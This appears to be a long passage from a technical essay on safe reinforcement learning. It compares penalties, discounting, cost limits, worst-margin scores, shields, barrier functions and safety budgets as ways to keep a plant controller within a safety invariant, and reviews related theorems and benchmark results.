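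If a run starts on the left with probability 60%, the 40% of runs that start on the right earn enough of the second reward for the controller to move right two-thirds of the time. If the probability of starting on the left is 80%, it can move right only a quarter of the time. If we add w times the second reward to the first, moving right earns 1 − w and staying earns 0, so a mixture is optimal only when w = 1. This is true for both starting probabilities, and every mixture ties at that weight, so the combined reward doesn't determine how often the controller should move right.

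Szepesvári notes that a problem with one limit always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state. Even that much randomness may be hard to defend in engineering, where people expect every decision to have an explanation. The plant's operators could avoid randomizing by running at high output on every fourth step, but the controller would then have to count steps.

A limit on risk also violates more of the classical axioms than a lexicographic ranking does. Bowling and colleagues show that it breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. Suppose the plant's limit is a 1% risk of a breach. Plan A has a 1% risk and earns 50 units, and plan B has a 2% risk and earns 100, so only A is acceptable. If a coin toss decides whether the plant runs, B's overall risk falls to 1% and its expected earnings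 to 50 units, while A's fall to 0.5% and 25 units. Both plans now meet the limit and B is better, even though the coin toss doesn't change how either plan works.

Penalties work better when risk rises smoothly with output. In the dial example, each penalty above 500,000 has its own best setting, so the designer can pick the penalty that gives exactly the tolerated hazard. But that penalty gives the tolerated hazard only at one value of output. If the price of electricity doubles, so that a setting of x earns 2x units, the best setting under the same penalty also doubles and the added hazard quadruples. A fixed limit on risk would hold it steady when the price changes.

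### The case for a price

Perhaps the designer should have wanted from the start to penalize risk rather than forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that any government that permits a technology with even a tiny risk of accidents exposes many people to that risk, often knowing that some of them will almost certainly be harmed. An absolute ban on imposing risk would therefore rule out most technology.

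Nuclear regulators openly accept some risk. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC said that an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. Because this limit is above zero, it is incompatible with a rule of "never for any gain".

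The NRC's goal supports accepting some risk, but not every way of trading risk for output, because it sets a ceiling that does not rise when electricity becomes more valuable. A fixed penalty also leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, would accept exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

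The same regulator also imposes the pressure limit on the ANO-1 reactor. The operators may not exceed that limit even on a day when power is scarce, however much the extra output would earn. The safety goal covers the risk that remains because pumps and valves can fail even when the operators follow every rule. A reward sum with a penalty subtracts the same p whether the controller risked the breach for profit or could not have prevented it.

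## What happens when the controller is learned

The rankings and penalty thresholds so far describe the best policy for a plant with known transition probabilities. A learned controller has only samples from the plant, and whether it keeps an invariant can depend on a hazard too rare to appear in those samples.

Suppose one plant has a hazard of zero and another has a hazard of one in a billion per step. The second gets through a million steps without a breach 99.9% of the time, so the two records will almost certainly look alike. Yet only the first plant keeps X forever, because the second is certain to breach eventually. Ruling out the second plant's hazard with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion steps without a breach. A simulator that runs a million steps per second needs 50 minutes for that, assuming it reproduces the hazard. For a hazard of one in 10^15, it needs 95 years.

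### Tiny errors in the model

A learner can estimate the transition probabilities from its samples and compute the best policy for the estimated model. This works well if a small error in the model causes only a small loss in the plant. Alur and colleagues call a requirement with this property robust. For every tolerance ε > 0, there must be a δ > 0 such that, if every estimated transition probability is within δ of the true one, any policy that is optimal in the model scores within ε of the best possible score in the plant.

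Their Theorem 7, which adapts an example from Littman and colleagues, shows that invariants are not robust. In the plant version, the controller can either keep running or order an overhaul. In the true plant, running never leads to a breach and the overhaul always does. The estimated model instead gives running a hazard of one in a million and the overhaul a one-in-a-million chance of making the plant safe forever. In the model, a controller that keeps running is certain to breach eventually, so the overhaul is the better choice. Choosing it in the true plant reduces the chance of keeping the invariant from 1 to 0. Any smaller nonzero error does just as much harm.

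The same example shows that long-run averages are not robust either. Discounted sums are robust, by the simulation lemma. Suppose the controller earns 1 unit per step until the first breach, with γ = 0.99 and perfect safety scaled to 1. Under the flawed model, running then scores 0.9999 and the overhaul scores 0.000001, so the controller correctly keeps running. Discounting tolerates the error for the same reason that it gives distant breaches little weight. A hazard of one in a million does almost all its damage after the first few hundred steps, when breaches have little effect on the score.

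Theorem 8 rules out a wide class of ways to give the invariant this tolerance by converting it into a discounted reward. Alur and colleagues call these conversions step-wise sampling-based reductions. Such a reduction builds a new task around the plant. It may add memory, such as a record of breaches, or use its own randomness, for instance to end the run with some fixed probability. It takes at most one step in the plant for each step of the new task, and it has to work without knowing the transition probabilities. By the theorem, no such reduction from invariants to a robust requirement guarantees that nearly optimal policies for the new task nearly keep the invariant.

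The proof compares the true plant with the flawed model. The reduction does not use the transition probabilities, so it turns both into new tasks that differ only slightly. Because the new requirement is robust, an optimal policy for the model's task is nearly optimal for the plant's task. If the guarantee held, that policy would nearly keep the invariant in the true plant. It would also be optimal for the invariant in the model, where the only optimal choice is the overhaul. But the overhaul causes a breach in the true plant, so the guarantee cannot hold.

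Averaging with a breach record avoids the contradiction because the average isn't robust. It ranks every policy correctly, but a learner that maximizes it in an estimated model may still order the overhaul. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust reduction to discounted reward exists when each step of the new task can take an unlimited number of plant steps. They add that such a task would be hard to simulate, since a single step might take arbitrarily long.

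### No sample size is large enough

Learning theorists often look for a guarantee called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the learning algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and the designer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level. The algorithm must guarantee, with the chosen confidence, that at most N of its policies fall short of the best one by more than the tolerance. The number N is fixed in advance and may depend on the number of states and actions, the tolerance and the confidence level, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward, but none exists for invariants (Theorem 9).

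For example, suppose the plant starts on cooling loop 1, and the controller may switch permanently to loop 2. In one version, loop 1 is perfectly safe and loop 2 has a tiny hazard, and in the other, the hazards are reversed. No policy is close to optimal in both versions. A policy that has a 90% chance of staying on loop 1 forever does well if that loop is safe, but has at least a 90% chance of a breach if it isn't.

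Suppose an algorithm came with a guarantee of at most N = 1 million wrong policies. If the hazard is one in 20 million, there is a 90% chance that no breach occurs while the algorithm produces its first 2,000,001 policies, whichever loop is faulty. Without a breach, it has no evidence to tell the two plants apart. Each of these policies is wrong for at least one plant, so more than a million are wrong for the same plant, which exceeds N. The same argument works for any larger N if the hazard is small enough.

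The same limit applies to average reward, because recording breaches lets any invariant be expressed as an average reward. Alur and colleagues also cite a concurrent result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that a temporal-logic requirement has a PAC algorithm if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a history satisfies it. A PAC algorithm therefore exists for "keep X for the next 10,000 steps" but not for "always keep X".

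The guarantee can be restored if the learner is given the smallest nonzero transition probability, because it can then calculate how long to wait before treating an unseen breach as impossible. If that minimum is 1/1,024, for instance, the chance that a possible breach stays unseen for 7,100 steps is less than one in 1,000. For a real plant, though, nobody is likely to know the minimum.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, have the learner guess it. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the minimum is 1/2^k and aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of 1/2^k. It simulates the plant long enough to achieve this if the guess is right, and computes a policy from deliberately low estimates of the transition probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

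1. At some stage the guess drops below the true minimum, and from then on the stated tolerance and failure probability are valid.
2. At some later stage the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal.
3. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

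The algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. The theorem covers reaching a goal, but Palasamudram and colleagues explain that other temporal-logic requirements reduce to this problem. For an invariant, the goal is to reach a viable state without violating the invariant on the way.

If one of the cooling loops has a hazard of one in a billion, the guess becomes small enough at stage 30. The learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the hazard it is trying to detect. At stage 25 it may still be recommending the faulty loop. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which raises the discount factor toward 1, has the same weakness, although the paper was the first to show that temporal-logic requirements can be learned in the limit.

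These results describe the worst case. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even in plants with continuous states, and suggest that realistic plants have extra structure that makes learning possible. In many plants, the temperature drifts toward the edge of its band long before crossing it, so a learner gets plenty of warning. The theorem applies fully to a fault that gives no warning, such as a valve that sticks once in a billion operations.

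### Discounting the requirement itself

Two years later, Alur, Bastani and colleagues responded in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* by changing what "always" means in linear temporal logic (LTL). In their version, every "always" and "eventually" has a discount factor λ below 1. If the first breach happens at step n, "always X" scores 1 − λ^n, and a history without a breach scores 1. The expected score is the chance of keeping X until a random deadline, as with discounted reward, but the deadline is now explicitly part of the requirement.

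With λ = 0.99 and a hazard of one in a billion, a controller that stays on the faulty cooling loop loses only a ten-millionth of a point. Either loop is close enough to optimal, so the learner no longer has to identify the faulty one.

Their Theorem 2 proves that a PAC algorithm exists for every requirement in this logic. The algorithm first chooses a number of steps T after which nothing can change the score by more than the tolerance ε. It is enough that

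T ≥ log ε / log λ

where λ is the largest discount factor in the requirement. For ε = 0.01, T is 459 steps at λ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at λ = 0.9999. The algorithm then treats the plant as a task that lasts T steps, stores the history of relevant events in the state and pays the whole score as a reward at the end. Existing PAC methods can solve this finite task, and a policy within ε of its optimum is within 2ε of the optimum for the original requirement.

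If all the discount factors are equal, Theorem 3 gives a finite reward machine whose discounted sum equals the score. For an invariant, the breach record can serve as this machine, giving a reward of 1 − λ per step until the first breach and 0 afterward.

The price is that a history can violate a requirement and still score well, because the logic counts a delayed failure as a partial success. With λ = 0.99 throughout, the scores look like this:

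| Requirement | History | Ordinary logic | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the band | In the band for 459 steps, then never again | Violated | 0.99 |
| In the band from some point on | In the band for 459 steps, then never again | Violated | 0.99 |
| Always in the band, and outside it at least once | In the band for 69 steps, then outside | Violated | 0.50 |

The requirement in the last row contradicts itself, so no history can satisfy it. The discounted version still has a best policy, which balances the two halves by waiting 69 steps before it leaves the band. If different parts of a requirement have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because the right time to act can depend on exactly how long the plant has been running.

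This trade is fair for a designer who would be content with a very long run, but a regulator who wrote "always" into a license did not agree to it. The trade is at least stated in the requirement, where a reviewer can see it.

### What a large penalty does to training

Designers who keep an ordinary discounted reward usually add a penalty for breaches. In a deterministic plant, any penalty above the threshold works equally well in theory, because the optimal controller never breaches the requirement. But a controller in training often does, since it has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to a breach.

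Suppose an early policy has a one in 10,000 chance of a breach at each step, and the penalty for a breach is a million units. The average penalty is then 100 units per step. A batch of 10,000 steps has no breach 37% of the time, one breach another 37% of the time, and two or more otherwise, so the estimated penalty per step jumps between 0, 100, 200 and higher values from batch to batch. If high output adds 0.2 units of reward per step, the learner can't detect that gain amid so much variation.

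Massiani and colleagues warn in *Viability of Future Actions* that very large penalties can make training numerically unstable when a neural network or another approximation estimates the values. Large penalties can also reduce exploration. If a controller's first few attempts at a useful maneuver end in breaches, it may stop trying the maneuver before learning to do it safely.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the tradeoff in a small grid world where an agent must walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. A quarter of the time, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5 units. Small penalties produced policies that entered the lava, and large ones lengthened training.

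Their remedy is to estimate the penalty during training. The algorithm keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values that it has estimated for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with

the lower of (lowest reward) and (lowest value − highest value)

If the estimated values range from −1 to 1, for example, entering the lava earns −2. The rule uses the theoretical formula for a deterministic task, in which the agent's choices fully determine whether it ends safely. In random environments, each accident lowers the value estimates, which increases the penalty. In the grid world, the learned penalty grew as the researchers made the agent's movements more random.

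This keeps the penalty in proportion to the other rewards without the designer having to choose a number. But the estimate depends on the agent's experience so far, so a hazard that has never caused a breach in training doesn't affect the estimate.

### Rewarding random actions

An entropy bonus, which rewards the controller for choosing its actions at random, rules out perfect safety at any finite penalty. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and the factor in front of it is called the temperature, α. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

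e^(Q(s, a)/α)

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, including future bonuses. Since this expression is never zero, Massiani and colleagues replace exact safety with δ-safety: in a viable state, no action that would make a breach unavoidable has a probability above δ. Their Theorem 2 states that for any δ above zero, some finite penalty is enough.

That penalty must be larger when the temperature is higher. In the earlier example with L = 100, a controller with a penalty of 27.3 skipped about one inspection in 8,100 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, it skipped 29% of inspections with the same penalty, and restoring the original rate required a penalty of about 250. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

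Even a δ of one in a million does not guarantee that the invariant holds. If a plant's controller acts once an hour and always has an unsafe action available with that probability, it would take one about every 114 years on average. Always taking the most probable action removes this risk after training if the penalty is large enough, but it does not prevent breaches during training, when the controller still picks its actions at random.

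The entropy bonus helps, though, by adding a safety margin on top of the penalty for breaches. Next to a cliff, a walker has three safe directions instead of four, so a safe policy can earn an entropy bonus of at most ln 3 (about 1.10) there, compared with ln 4 (about 1.39) in the open. The optimal policy therefore tends to stay away from the edge, and a higher temperature keeps it farther away.

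To test whether the margin helps, Massiani and colleagues trained controllers without disturbances and then added random noise to their actions. In one task, a controller balances a pendulum that starts upright. A tilt of more than 90 degrees counts as a breach. The reward encourages a tilt of 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at that angle. With a penalty of 90 units, all the trained controllers tilted the pendulum toward the target without passing the point where a breach became unavoidable. Those trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood noticeably stronger noise over 100 test episodes.

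A simulated one-legged hopper, with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy postures, also became more robust as the temperature rose, but it hopped more slowly. In some training runs, the hopper learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying healthy. Standing still is an excellent policy if the invariant is the only requirement, but a plant operator would probably also need the system to do its job.

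### Penalties and constraints in simulated robots

Much of the experimental work on safe reinforcement learning uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, or its successor Safety Gymnasium. In a typical task, a robot receives a reward for reaching goals and a separate cost for entering hazards. Designers can either penalize the cost or set a limit on it.

The most common way to enforce a limit is to adjust the penalty during training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates a penalty factor, called a Lagrange multiplier, by the rule

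new factor = old factor + step size × (average cost − limit)

and never lets it fall below zero. If the robot exceeds the limit, the penalty rises until the robot becomes more careful. If the robot stays under the limit, the penalty falls again. The penalty reacts late, so the cost tends to swing above and below the limit.

In the high-output example from the previous section, no fixed penalty singled out the best policy within the risk limit, which shows why the swings can be hard to remove. As the penalty adjusts, the policy can alternate between always and never running at high output. The average over all of training can then be right even though no single policy stays within the limit and makes good use of the risk it allows.

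A limit of zero is the closest match to an invariant. With that limit, this rule can only raise the penalty, because a cost is never negative. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested that case on a hard version of the Safety Gym task PointGoal1. A robot drives across a plane toward a goal that moves whenever the robot reaches it, and touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers compared four methods over 10 training runs each: the standard algorithm TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the constraint method CPO, and TRPO with their estimated penalty.

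The first three methods earned high returns but still had a relatively high failure rate, and their episodes were short and often ended in a collision. The estimated penalty greatly reduced failures but earned somewhat lower returns. So a well-chosen penalty can work better than explicit constraints, at least when a breach ends the run. In the original task, where the robot carries on after touching a hazard, the estimated penalty still produced fewer unsafe steps than the other methods, but the robot struggled to earn reward. The theory behind the penalty does not cover runs that continue after a breach, so it does not cover a plant that recovers from one.

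A newer comparison favors constraints, with a much looser definition of safety. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction to the Lagrange multiplier that applies only while the robot exceeds its limit. The correction is stronger where a change of policy has little effect on the cost and weaker where it has a large effect, which is meant to prevent overshooting. They tested 12 methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of 10 million steps each. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. These are some of the results for PointGoal, one of the four navigation tasks:

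| Method | How it controls the cost | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Adjusted multiplier with a scaled correction | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| IPO | Barrier that steepens near the limit | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| APPO | Adjusted multiplier with a quadratic penalty | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| CPO | Constraint on each policy update | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PPO-Lag | Adjusted multiplier | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| EPO | Penalty set by a separate network | 20.2 | 24.6 |

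CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit, here and on the other three navigation tasks. Its margin over APPO is small, and its results are more mixed for walking and running robots. On HalfCheetah, a running task, another method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with CSPO's return of 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and locomotion, but they list a single penalty factor for each penalty method, such as 20 for P3O. Some of the difference may therefore come from tuning.

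The paper also reports that, during training on PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to get back under the limit after exceeding it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so even the faster recovery took about 62,000 steps. CSPO exceeded the limit 66 times on average and PPO-Lag 112 times. On PointButton, CSPO exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lag (104 times versus 83) but again recovered faster.

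The starting value of the penalty multiplier also affected the results. At 0.1, CSPO became so cautious that it earned less reward and left part of its cost allowance unused. Values from 0.001 to 0.05 all led to similar results. PPO-Lag was more sensitive to the starting value. High values made its policies overly cautious, and low ones led to long periods over the cost limit.

None of these methods was designed to keep an invariant. If each unsafe step costs 1 unit, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard, and a method that averages 23.7 counts as safe. On Swimmer, one of the locomotion tasks, CSPO's average cost fell to 4.8, which would still mean about five unsafe steps per episode.

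## Keeping the invariant outside the reward sum

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode takes safety out of the reward, but it is still far from "always keep X". A designer who wants an invariant needs a requirement without the three faults of reward sums. Discounting makes late breaches cheap, averaging ignores any finite number of breaches, and a finite penalty lets the controller trade breaches for gains. The main candidates compare as follows:

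| Requirement | Makes late breaches cheap | Ignores finitely many breaches | Lets gains pay for breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive limit on discounted cost | Yes | No | Up to the limit |
| Limit on average cost | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best possible worst step | No | No | No |
| The same, discounted | Yes | No | No |
| Only actions that keep the plant viable | No | No | No |
| Safety budget of zero, infinite cost for exceeding it | No | No | No |
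| The same budget, finite cost | Yes | No | Yes |

### Limits on cost

In a constrained problem, breaches add to a cost sum that the designer limits separately from the reward. Suppose a breach adds 1 unit of cost per step before discounting, γ is 0.99, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 0.01. A one-step breach at step T then adds 0.99^T, which first drops below 0.01 at T = 459. The controller may therefore plan a one-step breach that is sure to happen, as long as it comes at step 459 or later. From step 917 onward, it may let the temperature leave the band for good, because an endless breach adds 100 times as much as a one-step breach starting at the same time.

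The limit restricts how much the controller can trade breaches for reward, but the controller will use its whole allowance whenever a breach increases reward. Limiting the long-run average cost doesn't help, since a plant that overheats a thousand times and then never again has an average cost of 0.

A limit of exactly 0 on the discounted cost matches the requirement, because that cost is 0 only if no breach ever happens. But a learning algorithm has to estimate the cost, and a breach that is sure to happen at step 1,000 adds only 0.00004 to it.

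A limit on expected cost also applies to an average over runs. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated double-pendulum task in which limiting the safety cost hurt performance. Two standard algorithms learned to put performance first from some starting positions and safety first from others. They met the limit on average, but the cost varied widely from run to run.

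A limit on the probability of any breach counts late breaches in full. With discount factor γ, a limit of d on discounted cost guarantees only that the chance of a breach by step T is at most d/γ^T. For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.7% at step 100 and 20% at step 300. From step 459 the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Mestres and colleagues train controllers under a limit on the probability that a fixed-length run is unsafe. Their algorithm runs the current policy many times, labels each run safe or unsafe, and uses the labels to estimate how a change of policy would affect that probability. Their guarantee requires at least 166,000 runs before each change of policy to estimate the probability to within one percentage point, with a failure chance of one in 1,000 per update. They used a practical version of the algorithm on a humanoid robot and a small drone, where some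 of the theory's assumptions did not hold.

A stricter option is to require that a run stay within the limit with probability one. This removes the averaging over runs, but in the version that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines, the limit still applies to a discounted sum. A run whose only breach comes at step 459 therefore meets a limit of 0.01. Probability one may also be unachievable. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical when random disturbances may be unbounded, and aims for a high probability instead.

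### Scoring a run by its worst step

Control engineers often measure how close a state is to a breach with a margin g, which is positive within bounds and negative outside. For a band from 60 to 80 degrees, g can be the signed distance to the nearest edge, which is 10 at 70 degrees, 2 at 78 and −3 at 83. They then score a run by its smallest margin. One reading of 83 caps the score at −3, whether it comes in the first hour or the thousandth year, and no amount of output can raise it.

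In a deterministic plant, the best achievable score V(s) from each state satisfies an equation that *CrossSafe* (2026) uses to build safety filters for robots:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. A state is viable if V(s) is 0 or more.

Like the undiscounted equation for the probability of staying safe, this one can have many solutions. If the plant can only stay at 70 degrees forever, it becomes V = min{10, V}, which every number up to 10 satisfies. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, put a discount back in to get a single answer. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* gives their update, which amounts to

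V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The update is a contraction, so the only solution for the plant at 70 degrees is now V = 10. Fisac and colleagues used this update to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

The discount also brings back the random deadline, because the first term scores the run as if it ended at the present step. Suppose one setting holds the temperature at 78 degrees forever, and another holds it at 70 for T steps and at 83 from then on. Their true scores are 2 and −3. With the discounted update, the first setting still scores 2, but the second scores 10 − 13·γ^T. At γ = 0.99, the second score is positive when T is at least 27, so a plant that will breach the limit counts as safe. When T is at least 49, that plant scores higher than the one that never breaches.

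At γ = 0.999, these thresholds rise to 263 and 486 steps. As γ approaches 1, the discounted score approaches the true one, but the contraction weakens and disappears at γ = 1. Omidi and colleagues found in a pendulum test that discounting enlarged the safe set. That test used a related formula from *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues.

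*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters for stable learning and accuracy. Each update takes the worst margin over n observed steps, where n is random and averages 1/(1 − λ). With probability δ^n, it also includes the estimated score of the state reached after those steps. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and raising λ toward 1 brings the result closer to the true score. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, the method found the boundary of the safe set more accurately than the discounted update. But at λ = 0.99 the average look-ahead is only 100 steps, so a breach much further away has little effect.

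*Safety and Liveness Guarantees* proves that discounting is conservative if the controller's task is instead to reach a target without a breach on the way. A run counts as a failure if the random deadline comes before the controller reaches the target, so discounting can only shrink the estimated set of good states. For an invariant, the designer can choose a target where the plant is certain to stay safe, such as a cold shutdown.

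*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a known safe set as the target to reach. A safe arrival after T steps is worth β^T, where β is the discount factor. Since β^T is positive for every T, a policy's discounted value is positive in exactly the states from which it has a positive chance of arriving safely. Discounting does less harm here than with an "always keep X" requirement because arrival only has to happen once, and a finite record can confirm it.

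*Safety and Liveness Guarantees* also compares this kind of objective with an ordinary reward sum, using a simulated particle that must pass obstacles to reach a target. The sum worked well only with a suitable penalty, and even then the particle often passed close to the obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the sum failed in the region behind them. The comparison somewhat favors the worst-step method, which used γ = 0.9999 while the sum used γ = 0.95. At 0.95, a penalty 100 steps away keeps only 0.6% of its weight.

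In a random plant, the expected worst margin can also rank policies wrongly. With an upper limit of 80 degrees, a policy that keeps the temperature at 70 but has a 1% chance of reaching 83 scores 9.87, while one that always stays at 78 scores 2. If the margin is 1 within bounds and 0 outside, the expected score is the probability of never breaching, as it is for average reward with a breach record.

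### Allowing only actions that keep the plant viable

The worst-step score leaves out everything else the plant has to do. Engineers can use it to find the viable states, then let another controller maximize output within them. A shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would take the plant out of the viable states with one that keeps it there.

A control barrier function also enforces the invariant outside the reward sum. It is a smooth function of the state that is 0 or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside. At the edge of the set, at least one action must keep the function from decreasing, and the controller may use only such actions there.

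When the designer knows the viability kernel and the plant starts inside it, restricting the actions removes all three faults, whatever the controller is maximizing. Even with γ = 0.5 and a reward of a billion units for each skipped inspection, the controller inspects, because skipping is not an allowed action. The rewards and the discount factor affect only which safe policy it chooses. The restriction also works when the controller is badly trained or still exploring at random.

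This protection can be so strict that it leaves the controller nothing to optimize, as in the plant with h = 0. The rule excludes high output even if high output adds a hazard of only one in 10^15. If h is positive, no action keeps the plant perfectly safe, so the designer has to go back to limiting risk.

If the designer does not know the whole kernel, a smaller safe set is enough, provided the controller can always stay inside it. Massiani and colleagues note that barrier functions typically protect such a subset. Choosing one is difficult because some subsets contain states from which the plant cannot avoid leaving. They add that designing a valid barrier function is often as hard as designing an optimal controller.

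The designer can also try to learn which actions are unsafe. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) give the learner a second signal, separate from the reward, that indicates damage. Their algorithm uses this signal to identify unsafe actions regardless of the rewards, and works alongside ordinary learning methods. But a learner with no other information has to cause some damage before it can learn what to avoid.

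Learned safe sets contain errors. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees* measured how often a learned value predicted success where the policy failed. The rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. To catch these errors, a shield can simulate each proposed action followed by the learned safe policy, and allow the action only if the simulated run ends safely in the target. In the car tests, this reduced false predictions of success to zero, as it must when the simulator is accurate. The shield does not protect against faults that the simulator leaves out.

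### A safety budget in the state

Instead of limiting the expected cost, the designer can give the controller a safety budget and include what remains of it in the state. In Sauté RL, the budget starts at d and changes at each step by the rule

z(t+1) = (z(t) − cost at step t) / γ_s

where γ_s is the discount factor for safety costs. Once z falls below 0, an infinite cost replaces the ordinary cost of the task. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, all of them have infinite cost and the theorem does not apply.

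Dividing by γ_s makes an unused budget grow. With d = 0.01 and γ_s = 0.99, it grows by about 1% per step and exceeds 1 unit at step 459, which is enough to allow a breach. Setting γ_s to 1, as Sootla and colleagues did in their experiments, prevents this growth. If d is also 0, z stays at 0 until the first breach and is negative from then on, so its sign shows whether a breach has occurred.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, work out how much budget each action needs. They study runs that eventually end and count breaches without discounting. The smallest sufficient budget for action a in state s satisfies

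k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ (1 if the move to s′ may be a breach, otherwise 0) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

A policy is safe exactly when it never chooses an action whose k exceeds the remaining budget. In a plant with h = 0 that recovers after each breach, inspecting at normal output needs a budget of 0, and skipping one inspection needs a budget of 1. With a budget of 3, the best controller that stays at normal output skips exactly three inspections, so it has to keep count. With a budget of 0, the rule allows the same actions as a shield.

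The formula uses the worst possible next state, however unlikely, so a one-in-a-billion hazard counts as much as a breach that is certain to happen. If the plant had such a hazard at every step of an endless run, no finite budget would be enough. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise defines safe sets that depend on the remaining budget, so a state may be safe with a large budget and unsafe with a small one.

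Budgets can make planning much harder. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when a controller may never exceed its budget, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method is efficient when the costs can be written with few digits, such as when each step costs 0 or 1.

In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a finite number n, which brings back the problem of late breaches. Suppose the plant has a budget of 0, and the controller receives −n at every step from the first breach on. If the breach is delayed by L steps, always inspecting is better than always skipping only if n exceeds γ^(−L) − 1. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, the value in most of their double-pendulum experiments, always skipping is better when L is 528 or more.

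The method still did well in tests, which used five training runs and usually 100 test runs of each resulting policy. On a pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the budget added stayed within it in every test run, while competing methods sometimes exceeded it. In the more complicated Safety Gym, a few runs with the budget method exceeded it too.

Increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to additional violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The budgets in these tests allowed some unsafe behavior, so the results do not show how well the method keeps an invariant. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

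### The defense of a large penalty

Defenders of reward can reply that a designer who knows the dynamics does not need a shield. In a deterministic plant, any penalty above the threshold that Massiani and colleagues derived gives the same optimal policies as maximizing reward inside the viability kernel. Estimating that threshold can also take less knowledge than computing the kernel.

Massiani and colleagues show that a large enough penalty gives every viable state a higher value than any doomed state, so the kernel is the set of states whose value is above some cutoff. Under some smoothness conditions, the value function minus this cutoff is a control barrier function. But the right cutoff may be hard to find. In their satellite example, a cutoff of 0 works if all the task rewards are positive. When the reward penalizes high speed and use of the thruster, the cutoff has to lie between −4.54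 and −4.53.

The equivalence also holds only for optimal policies. A nearly optimal controller may still be certain to breach the invariant, whereas a shield would block every attempt to skip an inspection. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis no longer applies when a neural network approximates the values, because errors in the values of doomed states can then affect the values of viable states. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

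With a penalty, safety also depends on the rest of the reward. If the price of electricity doubles, the designer may have to double the penalty, but the list of allowed actions stays the same because it depends only on the plant's dynamics.
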